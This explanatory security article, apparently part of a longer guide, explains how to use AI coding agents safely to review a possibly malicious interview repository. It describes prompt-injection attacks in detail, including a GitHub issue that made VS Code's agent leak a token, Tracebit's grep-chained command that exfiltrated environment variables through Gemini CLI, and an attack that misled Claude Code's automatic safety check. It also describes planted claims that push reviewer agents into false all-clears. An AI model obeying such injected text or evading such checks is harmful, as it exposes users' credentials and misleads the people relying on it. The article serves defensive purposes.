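These reviewers approved nearly everything, while the models in the code study flagged nearly everything under a neutral prompt. Neither kind of verdict is very informative, even if nobody is attacking the reviewer. Before relying on an agent's reviews, a team could test the agent on both known safe and known harmful examples.

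### What current models can resist

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, covers agents doing long business tasks and includes several models from late 2026.

| Developer | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
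| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 7 percentage points, so the order of the best few is uncertain. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is too large to be chance, which suggests that upgrading an agent's model can help a lot.

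The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that organises attack competitions, reports results from a contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates aren't a clean measure of resistance to prompt injection, because the company's contests also cover jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules.

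*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model scored 99.99% for resistance to direct injections but 97.13% for indirect ones. The indirect figure is more relevant here because the recruiter's text reaches the agent through files. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model.

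The risk also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts to steer it in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The coding result is encouraging for the take-home test, but the developer can't assume it applies to an agent with a browser and other tools.

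Repeated attempts also made attacks on an earlier model much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. The lower rate of 63% suggests that the model resists some attacks very reliably and is much weaker against others, which an attacker who can rehearse will look for.

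Fixed tests can miss effective attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's Auto Mode, which replaces approval prompts with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and recorded no successes. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack that worked about 60–80% of the time. His sample was small, but an attacker who can choose what to send needs only one reliable attack. OpenAI said in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses those tests missed.

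These figures may also understate the risk in safety reviews, because injection tests usually count harmful actions, such as leaking data. An agent can give a false all-clear without taking any such action, and the refined explanations in the code-review study worked by argument rather than by giving orders. A model with a 2.4% injection rate could therefore be much easier to persuade that malicious code is safe than that rate suggests.

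Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the repository is malicious, and their agent correctly clears 90% of honest repositories. The value of the agent's verdict then depends on how often it clears malicious ones.

| Malicious repositories the agent clears | Chance of malice after an all-clear | Chance of malice after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 25% | 22% | 88% |
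| 76% | 46% | 71% |

The 76% comes from Claude Code's repeat reviews of refined changes, so it is only a rough guide to how a newer model would judge a whole repository. At that rate, an all-clear barely changes the developer's initial estimate of 50%, but a warning is still a good reason to stop.

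## A read-only first phase and the leaks it leaves

An agent's warning is useful even when its all-clear is weak evidence of safety, so the developer still has a reason to let it read the repository. But hostile text could mislead the agent into running a program, changing a file or sending a password to a stranger, which would be worse than a wrong answer. In a read-only phase, the developer removes the agent's ability to do these things before it opens the first file.

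### Six powers to take away

The label "read-only" is too vague to rely on. OpenAI's *Sandbox* uses it for a Codex mode in which the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands, so one careless approval can let the agent do either. A list of what the agent can no longer do is easier to check.

| Power removed | What could happen if the agent kept it |
|---|---|
| Loading project configuration | The repository's hooks and MCP servers run at start-up, and its instruction files reach the model as guidance |
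| Executing code | Installing or testing the project starts a backdoor |
| Writing files | The agent changes a file that another program later loads or runs |
| Open network access | The agent sends data to an address the author chose |
| Access to credentials | The agent reads a key or password, which it can then use or leak |
| Lasting memory | The agent saves a planted claim and starts later sessions believing it |

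In 2025, a researcher at GitHub found several attacks on VS Code's agent that show how these powers combine. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes one in which the user only had to ask the agent about a GitHub issue (a bug report or discussion page) that contained malicious instructions. The agent read the user's GitHub token from a local file and opened a web address containing the token, which sent it to the researcher's server. The VS Code team has since addressed the attacks.

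VS Code was supposed to prompt the user for confirmation before fetching a page from an unfamiliar site, but its loose address check let a site through if `.github.com` appeared in the right place in the address. A second version of the attack used VS Code's built-in browser, which needed no confirmation. Either hiding the token or blocking the network would have stopped both versions. Doing both is worthwhile because a single barrier can easily fail, as the address check did.

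Another of the attacks used the agent's editing tool. VS Code showed buttons to keep or undo each edit, but the file had already changed on disk. When the agent changed the command that launched one of the user's MCP servers, VS Code reloaded the settings and ran the new command before the researcher could respond. Reviewing an edit afterwards therefore protects the user much less than preventing it, at least for files whose changes take effect immediately.

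Memory is the least obvious item on the list. Claude Code can write notes for itself, a feature called auto memory, and Anthropic says it loads these notes at the start of every conversation. Suppose the recruiter wrote in the README that security scanners always misreport the `tests` folder. If the agent saved that as a useful fact, a later session could begin with the recruiter's claim in the context, and the developer might not know where it came from.

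### An old rule for programs that handle hostile input

Security engineers call the general rule least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. An agent reviewing a stranger's code needs to read that code and exchange text with its model, but it doesn't need access to the developer's email or cloud account.

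Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman applied the rule to OpenSSH, the most widely used version of SSH, in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). An SSH server needs broad privileges because it has to check passwords and start sessions for any user. It also has to process data from strangers before verifying their identity. A bug in the code that handled this data could therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine.

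Privilege separation splits the server into two processes. One handles the stranger's data, but runs with almost no privileges and can access only an empty folder instead of the real disk. The other, called the monitor, keeps the privileges and accepts only a short list of requests, such as checking a password. It checks that each request is allowed at that stage of the login. An attacker who takes over the first process can make those requests, but can't do much else.

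In the read-only phase, the model corresponds to the unprivileged process and the harness to the monitor. Better models help, but the harness's limits hold even if the model obeys every instruction in the repository. These limits fail if the harness has a bug or accepts too many kinds of request.

### Setting up the interview repository

The developer with the take-home test could arrange this on an ordinary laptop.

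1. Download the repository without opening it in an editor or installing anything. An ordinary `git clone` copies the files without running the project's code. If the recruiter sent a zip archive, delete any `.git` folder inside it, since that folder can carry the kind of Git settings that Sonar exploited.
2. Create a new, empty folder somewhere else and start the agent there. Neither folder should contain the other.
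3. Give the agent access to the repository as an extra folder to read.
4. Remove its tools for running commands, editing files and fetching web pages, and disconnect its MCP servers.
5. Check which tools remain before asking anything.
6. Ask what would run during installation or testing, and request file names and line numbers.
7. End the session afterwards. The recruiter's text is still in the conversation, so the developer should start a new one for other work.

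The second step avoids the permission circle because the developer never has to declare the repository trusted. If the agent asks whether they trust the folder, they can honestly say yes, because it is their own folder and it is empty.

In Claude Code, the `--restricted` flag covers most of the fourth step. Anthropic built it for shared machines on which Claude Code must not run commands or read other people's settings. The flag removes the built-in tools for running commands and fetching web pages, confines the file tools to the session's working folders, and makes Claude Code ignore the user's and project's settings files.

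The flag leaves some gaps. In *Claude Code v2.1.248 Major Updates*, Ishikawa (2026) compared the tools available with and without it. With the flag, the command tools disappeared, the number of skills fell from 91 to 17, and no plugins loaded. But MCP servers connected through Ishikawa's Claude account stayed connected until he added a second flag, `--strict-mcp-config`. If a developer had linked their email that way and used only the first flag, the agent could still have accessed it.

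The file-editing tools also remain, so the developer has to name the permitted tools. The full command might look like this:

```
claude --restricted --strict-mcp-config --tools "Read,Grep,Glob" --settings ~/review.json
```

The three named tools read files, list them and search their contents. The settings file at the end tells Claude Code where the repository is. The developer could also add `--safe-mode`, which stops auto memory from loading. Because versions differ, it's still worth checking the resulting list of tools, as Ishikawa did.

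With this setup, the agent can't inspect all the code that `npm install` would run, because much of it is in packages downloaded from outside the repository. The agent can still list those packages and point out strange names. The developer could download suspicious packages as archives, without installing them, and add them to the folder.

### Whether an agent obeys instruction files in folders it only reads

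Claude Code's version of `AGENTS.md` is `CLAUDE.md`. Whether a harness loads the recruiter's copy of either file as guidance depends on where the repository is relative to the agent's working folder.

| Location of the repository | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| It is the working folder | Loads the instruction files at start-up | Loads them at start-up |
| It is inside the working folder | Loads a folder's instruction file once the agent opens another file there | Doesn't load them at start-up |
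| It is elsewhere, and the user adds it for reading | Doesn't load them by default | Doesn't load them at start-up |

The middle row is easy to get wrong. A developer might clone the repository into a clean folder and start Claude Code from the clean folder, thinking that this keeps the two apart. According to Anthropic, when the agent first reads a file in the repository, Claude Code loads the repository's `CLAUDE.md` into the conversation as instructions. The same can happen with `AGENTS.md` if the developer has no `CLAUDE.md` of their own in or above the clean folder.

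Codex gathers its instructions once, when it starts. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it searches from the top of the project down to the current folder. It therefore does not search a repository in a neighbouring folder.

Another trap in Claude Code is that the two ways to add a folder behave differently. Anthropic describes added folders as granting file access rather than configuration, with exceptions for folders added with the `--add-dir` flag, from which Claude Code loads skills, commands and subagents (helper agents with their own instructions). If the user instead lists the folder under `additionalDirectories` in a settings file, Claude Code grants file access and loads none of these, which is why the command above uses a settings file. The difference matters even for someone who only wants to read, because Datadog Security Labs showed that skills can run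 commands before the model has seen their text.

The model may still open `AGENTS.md` as an ordinary file, as it could in Bob's safe mode, but the text then arrives as tool output instead of as guidance from the project's owner. This probably helps, because developers train models to treat the two differently, although GitHub's researcher found that leading models of 2025 still followed instructions in tool output.

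### How a request to describe a repository ran a command

In 2025, Gemini CLI users could be attacked if they opened a stranger's repository and asked something like "Tell me about this repo", even though the task looked read-only. They didn't need to declare the code trusted or use a risky mode. Tracebit, a security company, reported the flaw on June 27, two days after Google released the program.

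Tracebit's repository contained a harmless Python script and a README with the full text of a common software licence. A programmer would recognise the licence within a few words and stop reading. The model read all of it, including the instructions Tracebit had placed in the middle.

These instructions led the agent to ask permission to run `grep`, a standard text-search program, to look for setup instructions in the README. This is a sensible request, and Gemini CLI offered to allow `grep` for the rest of the session. Many users would accept, since finding something often takes several searches.

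The agent then proposed a second command that began with a `grep` search but went on to send the user's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to an outside server. Gemini CLI compared only the start of the command with the list of approved programs, so it treated the command as another search and ran it without asking. The attacker could also push the harmful part out of view by filling the middle of the command with blank space, so that the user saw only a search and then a pleasant description of the code.

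Google at first rated the report low severity, then raised the rating on July 23 and released a fix two days later in version 0.1.14. By then, several other people had independently found the weak matching. The fixed version displays the whole command and asks the user to approve each additional program in it.

Google told Tracebit that its security model relied on sandboxing, and that users who chose not to use a sandbox saw a permanent red warning. But running without a sandbox was the default, so most of these users probably hadn't made a choice. Tracebit saw the warning throughout its own attack, and the warning didn't stop the command.

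Tracebit also examined Codex and Claude Code, and neither appeared vulnerable. Both parsed commands more carefully, and their models seemed more resistant to the injected text. The check was brief and covered mid-2025 versions, so it provides little evidence about other attacks or later releases.

Claude Code's current rules show how much work careful matching takes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code splits a combined command into its parts and requires each part to be allowed, which would have blocked Tracebit's trick. It usually runs `find` without asking, but not if the command includes an option that deletes files or starts other programs. It asks before running a command that moves to another folder and runs Git there, because Git might run that folder's hooks. It also asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters.

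Each of these exceptions presumably exists because someone realised that a command meant for reading could do something else. It's simpler to give the agent no command tool during the first phase. The agent can then search the repository with a built-in search tool, which doesn't accept a second command added to the end of a search.

### Asking permission and enforcing a limit

An approval prompt controls whether an action starts, while operating-system enforcement limits what a program can reach as it runs. In Tracebit's attack, Gemini CLI relied on approval alone. The second command would have failed in a sandbox that hid the user's keys and blocked the network, even though the user had in effect approved it.

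In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. But Anthropic points out that this boundary is only a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user can. Interactive sessions now normally start in auto mode, and Rehberger showed that this mode's automatic safety check can also be misled.

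On a Mac, Codex uses the system's own sandbox, Seatbelt, which instructions in a README can't influence. Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the chosen limits.

However, a sandbox restricts only what is inside it, and current products leave out different things.

| Setup | What the sandbox restricts | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Codex permission profile | Local commands and the programs they start | MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools, and anything the user approves beyond the limits |
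| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | File tools, MCP servers and hooks |
| VS Code's agent sandbox | Shell commands, plus MCP and language servers if configured | Built-in tools |
| All of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine | Commands, file tools, MCP servers and hooks | Permitted network traffic and shared folders |

The second and third rows are a particular problem for a read-only phase, because the agent does nearly all its work with built-in file tools, which run outside the sandbox in both products. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox would stop a shell command from reaching protected files, but the file tools would still follow the permission rules. According to VS Code, turning on its sandbox doesn't block outgoing network traffic by default, so users have to configure that separately.

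File tools can enforce limits too, if the harness checks carefully. A repository can contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, such as the developer's SSH key. If the harness checked only the link's own location, the key would appear to be inside the repository. Claude Code checks both the link and the file it leads to, and an allow rule applies only if both match. This is good protection, but it can fail if the harness has a bug, whereas an operating-system sandbox would still apply.

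Codex comes closer to what the developer needs. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a built-in `:read-only` profile, which stops commands from changing files. Network access is off unless a profile turns it on. But the built-in profile isn't designed to hide the user's own files, so the developer should write a profile that denies access to the whole disk and then permits only the repository and the system files that common tools need. The agent could still start the backdoor under this profile, and the backdoor could read the repository, but it couldn't send anything out.

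The developer also has to avoid combining the new profile with the older `--sandbox read-only` option. If they start Codex with that option, Codex ignores the profile, including its rules about which files to hide, so using both gives less protection than using the profile alone.

These rules also may not always work. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* warned its users that, as of April 2026, Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of configuration. OpenAI's permission profiles are still in beta, and later versions may have fixed this. The developer can check whether the profile blocks access by putting a fake password in a file outside the permitted folders and asking the agent to read it.

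The most thorough option is to put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, as Imankulov did with his rented server. But the sandbox may share a folder with the real machine. Docker's *Workspace trust* explains that Docker's sandboxes work directly on the user's project folder by default, so the agent's changes appear on the user's machine at once. The agent could add a Git hook that runs outside the sandbox the next time the user commits, and `git diff`, the usual command for reviewing changes, wouldn't show it. For a review, the user can easily avoid this by giving the sandbox a disposable copy of the repository or by sharing the folder read-only.

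### What still gets out

A perfectly configured read-only phase still lets some information out.

The agent sends what it reads to the company that runs the model. Anthropic says this happens with or without a sandbox, because the model can't respond without the text. This hardly matters for the take-home test, since the recruiter wrote the code and it may already be public, but it matters much more for a confidential manuscript or a contract. This exposure is also a reason to confine the agent to the repository. An instruction hidden there could lead the agent to read the developer's private files, which would then go to the provider even if the attacker never received them. Running the model on the developer's own machine would avoid this, as long as the agent's other tools stay offline.

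Permitted network destinations are a second leak. A developer might allow `github.com` so that the agent can look up a package, but anyone can have an account there, including the recruiter. If the agent can post to the site, it can send data to an attacker through an approved domain. OpenAI similarly notes that its domain rules control where traffic goes, not whether the destination deserves trust. Unless the question requires the web, it's better to allow only the connection to the model.

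On some systems, reading a file can use the network. Windows treats an address such as `\\server\share\notes.txt` as a file on another computer, and looking it up can send the user's Windows credentials to that computer. The README could contain an instruction for the agent to read such a file. Anthropic says Claude Code now makes a separate check before reading these paths, and that since version 2.1.292 the user can't switch off the prompt with a general rule allowing reads.

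The agent's answer can also contain links. GitHub's researcher leaked a token by putting it in a web address, and the same trick works if the agent prints the address and the developer clicks it. The developer's browser is outside the sandbox and may be logged in to their accounts. If the agent never had access to any secrets, the link can't leak much, but it could still lead to a convincing fake login page or a supposedly patched version of the project. The developer should treat links in the review as if the recruiter had sent them, and the safest interface would display them as plain text.

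The last leak is the verdict, which has to get out because the evaluation exists to produce it. The comparison with OpenSSH doesn't hold here, because OpenSSH's monitor checks a stranger's password itself when the unprivileged process passes it on. A compromised process therefore can't get the stranger in just by reporting that the password is valid. The harness has no comparable way to check the verdict "this repository is safe", so a false one passes through every barrier in the read-only phase.

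## Passing a verdict out of the isolated reader

Suppose the read-only agent writes a one-page report on the take-home project. The developer gives the report to their everyday agent, which can run commands and use their accounts, and asks it to continue the test. The README may have claimed that every reviewer must first run `npm run verify`, and the first agent may have copied this into its report as a helpful note. If so, the recruiter's instruction has reached an agent that can carry it out, even though that agent hasn't opened any of the recruiter's files.

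Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, warned that if a model reads untrusted text, its output may carry the same injection, or a modified version of it, to the next model. A model's report can therefore do harm by containing commands as well as by being false. Researchers have made good progress on keeping commands out of reports, but much less on preventing false ones.

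### Keeping the planner away from the text

Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes data between them and carries out actions.

If the developer asked such an assistant to summarise the README, it would work roughly like this.

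1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the README. The controller stores the text under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller passes the text to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the developer.

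The privileged model handles only the names of the variables, so an instruction in the README can't reach it. This works well for a summary that a person will read. It doesn't work if the privileged model has to decide what to do next based on what the README contains.

Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories and software checks the choice before passing it on. He still called the whole solution "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use. The displayed text can also trick the user into doing something harmful.

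### Fixing the plan before reading anything

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes a sensible plan, but the quarantined model has to get the address from the notes. If an attacker has edited the notes, the assistant follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

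The CaMeL system tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of emailing someone a reminder. Before reading any email, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for the address in it, and sends the reminder there. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Because the address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted. It sends the reminder if the user's policy recognises the address; otherwise, it can ask the user.

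This protection can make the agent much less useful. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with planted injections. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9% of tasks and 41.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of tasks. *Twin Agent* allowed three planning attempts instead of ten to save money, but it cites a completion rate of only about 35% from the original CaMeL paper. Stronger models might lose less. Users also have to write and maintain the policies, and may tire of approving exceptions.

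A fixed plan suits a reminder email better than a code review, where each file may determine which one to open next. The quarantined model could explore the repository freely and return a verdict before the plan continues, but this exposes the plan to what *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. The attacker can influence a value that determines which of the plan's existing steps run, though they can't add new ones. If the plan is to install the dependencies when the review finds nothing, the recruiter only needs a clean verdict to get them installed.

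### Making the protection less costly

Several later systems try to recover some of the lost usefulness, many of them through information-flow control, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and restricts what an agent may do with each kind. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Fides, which hides a tool's output from the planner only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted. A newer agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning instead of waiting for the harness to block a step. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help using the model o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for Fides.

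Strict labels can still sharply reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *SPA* (2026), a plan-first agent without them completed 53.0% of tasks, and only four of 949 attacks succeeded, all on banking tasks. Adding information-flow control stopped those four but reduced completion to 29.0%. Most of the security in that test therefore came from planning first, although the four successful attacks could still matter a great deal to a bank's customers.

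*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the plan could take, and a program searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. A developer could require that no path installs dependencies before a person has approved the review. If the search finds a violation, the planner receives the offending path and tries to repair the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

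*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks information through shell commands, whose effects are hard to predict. It runs each command in a sandbox, records which files and sites the command reads, and holds back any file changes until it has checked them against a policy. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval of every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer on a command-line benchmark, but task completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points. Flowsh also stores its labels with the files, so if the read-only agent saved its report through Flowsh, a later session using Flowsh would still treat the report as untrusted.

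### Permissions the text can't change

CapScope, a harness by Bouras and colleagues, lets the model read hostile text but keeps its permissions outside the conversation. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call takes the user's request and the project's file names and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this prediction and turns it into a fixed upper limit on permissions. When the main agent gives part of the job to a helper, the helper receives only a subset of those permissions, and the harness checks every tool call against them.

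Suppose one helper runs the tests and another edits the code. A malicious test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to put the new one in `src/auth/keys.py`. The helper running the tests may treat the message as genuine, but it has no permission to write source files. A single policy for the whole task couldn't prevent the edit, because it would have to allow source changes for the repair.

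The researchers tested five small Python repairs, with injections in five kinds of place, for a total of 300 runs.

| Permissions | Injected action carried out, of 75 | Repairs completed, of 75 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| One general policy | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, separate for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

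With CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, so the improvement came mainly from the harness blocking it. All three successful attacks used `AGENTS.md`. The tests covered only one model, qwen3.5-flash. Much of the extra time may have come from the model retrying actions that CapScope had blocked.

A related design binds each approval to the exact bytes that will run, so an approved command can't be swapped for another. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, reports that this design reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

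CapScope has two weaknesses that matter for the take-home test. The first model call includes file names that the recruiter chose, and the researchers didn't test injections in file names. CapScope also doesn't restrict what one agent writes to another. Bouras and colleagues note that injected text can influence how the main agent describes a helper's job, and therefore which permissions the helper gets within the fixed limit. A narrower report would help limit this influence.

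### A verdict that software can check

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the free-text report with a form. In the paper's bug-fixing agent, a quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a bug category from a fixed list, a file number, and the first and last lines of the suspicious code. The agent that edits the code never receives the bug report.

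A similar form would work for the interview repository.

| Field | Allowed values | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Result | "no finding", "finding" or "cannot tell" | The value matches one of the three exactly |
| Category | Runs code on installation, downloads code, reads credentials, disguises code, instructs AI agents, other | The value is on the list, and appears only with a finding |
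| File | A number from a list made before the review | The file exists |
| First and last line | Whole numbers | Both lines exist, are in order, and span at most 20 lines |

For a backdoor like the one Imankulov's agent found, the verdict might look like this, with invented numbers:

```
{"result": "finding", "category": "downloads code",
 "file": 14, "first_line": 201, "last_line": 209}
```

If any check fails, the software replaces the verdict with "cannot tell". It shows the developer the file's name and the nine lines, but passes only the form to the everyday agent. Jacob and colleagues could safely convert file numbers back into names for their second agent because only the bug report was hostile. In the take-home test, however, a file name could contain an instruction.

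The reader can also write an explanation for the developer. The software would keep this explanation from the everyday agent, as Willison's controller does with `$VAR2`. This protection ends if the everyday agent later opens the repository, because it will read the recruiter's text directly.

### How much a verdict can carry

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. Since *n* bits can distinguish 2^*n* messages, a choice among *k* values carries at most log2(*k*) bits. One of the three possible results therefore carries at most log2(3), or about 1.6, bits. Costa and colleagues use the same reasoning to rank a yes-or-no answer below a choice from a list, and both below free text.

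The whole form carries more information. Suppose the repository has 200 files of 1,000 lines each. Each file has 19,810 possible ranges of up to 20 lines, so with six categories there are 6 × 200 × 19,810 possible findings. Adding the other two results gives about 23.8 million possible verdicts, or 24.5 bits. A paragraph of 500 characters, each chosen from the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, can carry up to about 3,285 bits, more than enough for a command and a persuasive reason to run it.

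These limits apply to each answer, so a hundred answers with three options each could carry about 158 bits. The software should therefore limit the number of findings and follow-up questions. Jacob and colleagues similarly limit the length of lists, since an attacker might otherwise spell out a message in numbers.

Two experiments suggest how the width of the channel affects security and usefulness. Both had GPT-5.2 fix bugs from the same benchmark, with injections in the bug reports, but with different selections of tasks.

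| What the agent fixing the bug receives | Tasks | Bugs fixed | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole bug report | 232 | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 232 | 62.5% | 0% |
| Nothing | 232 | 0% | 0% |
| The whole bug report | 180 | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| A form with fixed fields | 180 | 45.0% | 0% |

The first three rows come from Hu and colleagues, and the last two from Jacob and colleagues. Short hints look like the best compromise when the attacker doesn't adapt. To test an adaptive attack, Hu and colleagues wrote hints designed to mislead the second agent and made the first agent copy them. At least one hint got past an injection detector in 57 tasks, and the second agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 tasks, or 4.7%. When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks worked.

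The form is probably less limiting in a safety review than in bug fixing, because an agent needs a lot of detail to repair a bug but much less to decide whether to stop.

### A false answer still fits

A narrow channel stops the report from carrying commands, but the answer can still be false. The recruiter needs only one false "no finding", which is one of the three allowed results and passes every check on the form. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception.

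In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can make the quarantined model return any answer of the permitted type. Their web agent sees placeholders instead of untrusted text and can ask the quarantined model only for a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. None of their test attacks succeeded in giving the agent commands. In many web tasks, a false answer would only make the agent less useful, but it becomes a security problem when the agent uses the answer to choose what to act on. A safety review usually needs the answer for that kind of choice.

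They limit the damage by examining each untrusted item in a separate call with a fresh context, so a malicious product review can't change how the model reads the others. For the take-home test, a harness could examine each file separately and report a finding if any call returned one. A reassuring README then couldn't influence the review of the fake test file, although comments inside that file still could. The approach could also miss an attack spread across several files that each look harmless alone, so it would work best alongside a review of the whole project.

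### Why a finding is worth more than an assurance

The developer can check a finding by reading a few lines, as with Imankulov's backdoor, but checking "no finding" means reviewing the whole repository again.

The harness can make part of an all-clear checkable by recording which files the reader opened. If the reader opened 41 of 63 files, the harness should change "no finding" to "cannot tell" and list the 22 unopened files. The recruiter's text can't alter this record, because the harness makes it without the model's input. The record doesn't show that the model understood the files, but it would show if the reader never opened the image containing the payload.

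A program can confirm some findings without a model's judgement. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source security scanner from Tencent. To test whether an outside agent will fetch addresses it shouldn't, the scanner sends it a request to open a page containing a secret marker. The scanner reports the flaw only if the marker appears in the agent's reply. If the marker doesn't appear, that shows only that this attempt failed. For the interview repository, a program could similarly confirm that a script named in a finding runs during `npm install`.

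A list of accurate findings can still mislead. The recruiter could plant enough harmless oddities to use up the limit on findings and keep the backdoor off the list. The software should therefore report when the reader reached the limit, and the developer shouldn't assume that fixing the listed problems makes the project safe.

### Advice for the auditing agent

AI-Infra-Guard also audits MCP servers and skills, so its developers had to consider how hostile material might mislead their own agent. They tell the agent to treat files and tool responses as data, never to follow instructions in them, and to watch for encoded or invisible text. The agent must not let the material change the audit plan, suppress a finding or end the scan.

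The developer can put the same rules in their request to the read-only agent, but the model may not follow them. AI-Infra-Guard also enforces some limits in software. It never runs the skill it is examining, keeps file reads inside the skill's folder, and doesn't let a tool's response add tasks or end the scan directly. But the model's output still determines when each stage ends, so persuasive text in a file might cause it to stop early.

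When auditing a skill, the agent compares what the skill claims to do with what its files do. Reading a password file may be reasonable for a configuration tool but suspicious for a spelling checker. The scanner rates each skill "normal", "suspicious" or "malicious", using "suspicious" for risky behaviour whose purpose is unclear. On the developers' own benchmark, the scanner caught 99.7% of harmful skills with Claude Opus 4.6 and wrongly flagged 6.6% of safe ones. With GPT-5.5, it caught 99.0% and wrongly flagged 18.7%. The cases came from skills collected from public marketplaces, so these scores don't show how well the scanner would do against an author who had tested skills against it first.

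For each problem it finds in an MCP server, the scanner reports the type, severity, a written description and a suggested fix. The software discards findings with missing fields, but a complete finding can still contain the attacker's words. The description and suggested fix are useful to a person, but a harness should remove them before passing the findings to an agent that can act on them.

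## Running the material in a disposable sandbox

A read-only agent can judge only the files it reads, however carefully the developer confines it. The take-home project may behave differently when it runs, because the computer may execute code that the agent never opened or that didn't exist when the agent looked. The developer may catch this by running the project on a disposable machine that holds nothing worth stealing and recording what it does.

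Most research on trial runs concerns skills, which are small enough to test by the thousand. Like repositories, skills can contain code, text for the model and instructions to download other software. The main findings should therefore apply to repositories too, although a large repository has more places to hide something and takes longer to test.

### Why the files inspected may not be the code that runs

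Review tools often skip files to save time or avoid false alarms. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine skill scanners, programs that check a skill before installation. Each scanner skipped some content, such as certain folders or file types.

Python saves compiled copies of source files so that programs start faster, and a project can include these copies. Python may run a compiled copy without checking that it came from the source file beside it. In *PyCache Trap*, Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested 100 skills whose compiled files did something their source files didn't. Each of seven scanners let at least 94 through, and none recognised the hidden behaviour.

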